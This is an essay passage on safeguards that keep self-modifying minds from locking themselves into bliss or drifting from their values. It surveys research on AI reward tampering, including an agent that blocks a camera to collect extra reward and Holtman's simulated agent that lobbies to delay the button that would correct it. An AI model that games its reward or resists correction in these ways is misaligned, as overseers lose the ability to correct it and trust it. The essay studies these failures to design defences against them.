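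The safeguard could be a program, which wouldn't give in to pleading. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man called Peer has an *exoself*, software outside his mind that can alter it. It gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* quotes a passage in which Peer has made 162,329 table legs and is looking forward to reaching 200,000. Before that, he proved new results in mathematics, wrote more than 300 comic operas, and studied the human brain for 67 years. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

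The exoself moves Peer out of every contented state without waiting for him to want to leave. But it does this by replacing what he cares about, so it causes value drift instead of preventing it. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how Peer also edits his own mind and invents pasts until little remains of David Hawthorne, the man he once was. He becomes a series of people connected only by a thin thread of memory, and finally gives up the idea that one real person lasts through all the changes.

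Yudkowsky finds the passage about table legs horrifying. He argues that Peer learns nothing from carving one more leg, and that if Peer can make himself love this work, he might as well make himself love tic-tac-toe. A commenter replied that people can enjoy making things without learning from each one, and asked why Yudkowsky, who could imagine carving one leg, wouldn't carve four and make a table. They disagree about whether Peer has escaped stasis or only added variety to it.

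The carpenter could have an exoself with a different job. It might store her original priorities, compare her conduct with them every New Year, and reset her dials if it had drifted too far from them. She would have to be unable to edit the exoself, because otherwise she could switch it off when she most needed it.

### Pleasure that keeps moving

Another approach is to change pleasure so that the agent can't get stuck in any single state. In *Wireheading Done Right*, QRI's Andrés Gómez-Emilsson describes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the zest that comes from exercise or stimulants, slow euphoria is the calm that comes from a hug or an opioid, and spiritual euphoria comes from a sense of the big picture. He warns against building a mind around only one of them. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours.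 Too much slow euphoria makes people unproductive.

He proposes that each kind of good feeling should fade with use and make the next one easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, work with zest in the morning, explore strange and creative states in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. If the carpenter's zest starts at 95 and falls by 10 points an hour, while the calm available to her starts at 45 and rises by 10, both will be at 70 after two and a half hours. From then on, she would feel better if she stopped working.

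The carpenter would leave each state willingly, so nobody would have to overrule her. However, she might get as stuck in the cycle as she would in a single state, since she would have no motive to leave a life that moved from zest to wonder to calm every day. The cycle could also continue unchanged after she hit her thumb, whereas Pearce's gradients are meant to signal the injury. Gómez-Emilsson also wants such minds to have an accurate picture of the world, which the cycle doesn't provide. She could also edit the cycle, and if she likes zest best, she will be tempted to stop it from fading.

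*A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* (2013), a post on the blog Cognition and Evolution, considers someone who wants to be healthy but loves chocolate. If she could change her own wiring, she could make chocolate less enjoyable or stop caring about her health, and she would be content either way. The post calls the extreme case, wireheading, *hedonic recursion*.

One possible safeguard against permanent bliss comes from the AI researcher Laurent Orseau, who described an agent that values only new knowledge. This agent cannot reward itself by planting information to find, because it already knows what it planted, so it has to keep exploring the world.

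The blog describes several problems with this solution. It works only if the agent cannot rewrite its basic aim. The agent might also build other agents that seek reward, just to learn from them. An agent that could be hurt would soon destroy itself by always looking for the unexpected. A self-modifying agent could also cheat by forgetting what it knows. The carpenter could erase her memory of the dovetail joint every night and enjoy discovering it again every morning.

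The post also offers two stopgaps. One is to make self-modification impossible, which is roughly how people live now, apart from drugs such as heroin. The other is to build an agent that cares strongly about its future and seeks pleasure more than it avoids pain, so that it would lose a great deal by dying. Such an agent wouldn't starve while pressing a lever for pleasure, but, as Argonov's formula suggests, it would have strong reason to look for safe, lasting bliss.

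### Formal designs for artificial agents

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict what an agent may do to its own reward. Their agent doesn't try to collect reward for its own sake. It treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. One set of its beliefs predicts what reward its sensor will report in each situation, and another predicts what reward the situation deserves. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every reward r and every situation s that might follow:

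probability that the sensor reports r in s = probability that s deserves r

One example is a chess agent that can either keep the game level or lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to losing being worth +1. A level game is worth 0 in both cases.

Without the restriction, the agent loses and rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward after a loss fits only the theory that losing is good, so the agent expects to become certain of that theory and values its plan at 1. The restriction rules out the plan because the rigged sensor would be certain to report 1, while the agent thinks there is only a one-third chance that 1 is the correct reward for a loss. Without the rigged sensor, the agent values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it keeps the game level.

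Everitt and Hutter proved that under this restriction, the agent values an action only for the situations it leads to and gains nothing by rigging its reward. The designer doesn't have to list every form of cheating. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum of 3. The restricted agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings all of these left the sensor accurate.

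The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer has to supply two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor hasn't been rigged. The proof also doesn't rule out accidental rigging.

The restriction would protect only an agent that already values something besides its feelings. If the carpenter treats satisfaction only as evidence that a table is good, she cannot set it to 100. But if she treats pain only as evidence about her thumb, she cannot turn the pain down either. She can turn it down if she values relief for its own sake, since relief then makes her situation better. A pure hedonist considers bliss exactly as good as it feels, so the restriction lets her turn up every pleasant feeling.

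An agent may also resist anyone who tries to correct it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step, it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby the public. The public will eventually press a button to end petrol production, and will do so at the end of step 6 if the agent doesn't lobby. A petrol car earns 2 points before the button is pressed and loses 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1.

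The agent loses 2 points for each step it spends lobbying, but each step of delay lets it earn 20 points instead of 10. In the simulations, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any influence, and with enough influence it delayed the press for the factory's whole life. A blissful carpenter might similarly use charm and excuses to delay a sister who had the authority to bring her back.

Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars built after the button press. At 2 points per car, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 2.5 it lobbied for people to press the button sooner. The compensation has to be exactly right, so his design, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, has the agent calculate it at the moment of the press. He proved that this works in a large class of simulated worlds, but other forces in a hostile world might still break the safety layer. The carpenter would need a similar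 setting for how much she minds being brought back, chosen so that she neither fights her return nor tries to cause it. She would have to be unable to change that setting herself.

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA, a training method that rewards an agent only for its current step, with an overseer judging whether that step seems likely to help later. In one test, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could collect extra reward for moving boxes, but the MONA agent did not. However, an agent trained this way may never learn a good long-term plan if its overseer doesn't recognize the plan's value.

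In the same year, Aran Nayebi proposed a design in which an agent always puts deferring to human overseers ahead of its task. He also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever stop being correctable. If edited minds are as varied as the programs in his proof, no guardian could always tell by inspection which ones were safe.

### Control by society

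Bostrom's main concern in 2004 was competition from minds that do nothing but work. He thought that preventing such minds from arising might require a "fossilized world" where nobody could experiment. He preferred to change the conditions for success, for example by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidising those that still enjoy life.

A country that did this alone would fall behind. If its economy grew by 2 per cent a year and a rival's economy started out the same size but grew by 3 per cent, the rival's would be about seven times as big after 200 years. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in this way. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or a shared moral code that enforced itself.

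A singleton could also regulate emotional control. It might impose waiting periods, ban any reduction in guilt, or require everyone who can adjust their emotions to appoint a guardian. But it could prolong stasis by sheltering blissful minds from competition, and its rulers might be able to adjust their own emotions too. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala doubts that a singleton would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually. He gives no separate argument against a singleton, and his general argument about competition wouldn't apply to a successful one, because it would have no outside competitors. His doubt is more convincing as a worry about whether anyone could establish a singleton in time and keep it stable.

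### Who holds the key

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who or what holds the key | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a locked return | Staying in bliss | A timer | Memories of bliss may bias the verdict |
| Slow change | Accepting hidden drawbacks | The agent | Slow edits can add up to the same drift |
| Ulysses contract or safety pact | Staying in bliss | Doctors, friends or an unedited copy | Guardians may misjudge the agent or give in |
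| Exoself | Staying in one state | A program | Values may drift from one state to the next |
| Cycle of pleasures | Staying in one state | The agent | The whole cycle may become stasis |
| Valuing only new knowledge | Rewarding oneself for nothing | Whoever fixed the aim | The agent may change its aim or erase its memory |
| Matching reward to beliefs about value | Rigging one's own reward | The designer | It allows bliss if the agent values only feelings |
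| Compensation for being corrected | Resisting a return | Authorised people | Hostile forces may break the safety layer |
| World authority | Competition and pressure to edit | Its rulers | Bad rules may become permanent |

### Stopping drift without stopping improvement

Suppose the carpenter had locked her values at 25, when she despised herself. The lock would have kept her from settling into permanent bliss, but also from getting over her self-contempt. Any safeguard that overrules her needs a standard for what counts as going wrong. The obvious standard is whatever she valued when she set up the safeguard, but a safeguard based on those values would also preserve any mistakes in them.

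A filter that blocks some changes to a mind's values can be better than a lock that blocks them all, even if the filter sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 70 per cent of the changes would be improvements worth 10 points each, and the other 30 per cent would be drift, with each change worth −40 points. With no safeguard, the average change is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. With the lock, the average is 0. With a filter that lets through 60 per cent of the improvements and 25 per cent of the drift, it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 40 = +1.2. But if only half of the changes were improvements, the average with the same filter would be −2, and the lock would be better.

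The filter has to distinguish improvement from drift, and Yudkowsky left open how. One possible test comes from Everitt and Hutter, whose agent can learn what is valuable but may not take an action that it expects to shift its beliefs about value in a particular direction. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge, where seeing milk should convince you that there is some but deciding to look should not.

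One test would rule out any change if the carpenter can predict how it will shift her priorities. She may learn something from a year with a boatbuilder, because she can't predict whether she will end up caring more about boats or tables. But she can predict which way her priorities will move if she sets her pleasure to 95, so she will learn nothing from that change about what is worth wanting. The test would rule out all ten edits if she knew how each would affect her. It would also rule out treatment for her self-contempt, because people seek such treatment for a change they can predict. She could make an exception for changes she already wants on reflection, but someone who already wanted permanent bliss could use the same exception.

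Another option is to make an edit permanent only if both the edited carpenter and her unedited copy approve it after a long trial. The copy would refuse the ten edits. It might also refuse the cure for self-contempt until it had watched her live without self-contempt for some time. When this rule fails, it usually leaves things as they are, which is sensible for a change that would be hard to undo. But it would be cruel to make someone with severe chronic pain wait a year for relief, especially if the dial could reset every day.

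Locking the carpenter's emotional dials wouldn't keep her values fixed. The reader who proposed the safety switch pointed out that growing up, falling in love and brain damage also change who people are, and that leaving emotions alone while everything around them changes has its own dangers. The carpenter could set her lock to expire after ten years so that an older, better-informed self could review it. But if her values had changed in other ways by then, the lock would expire just when she was most likely to misuse the dials.
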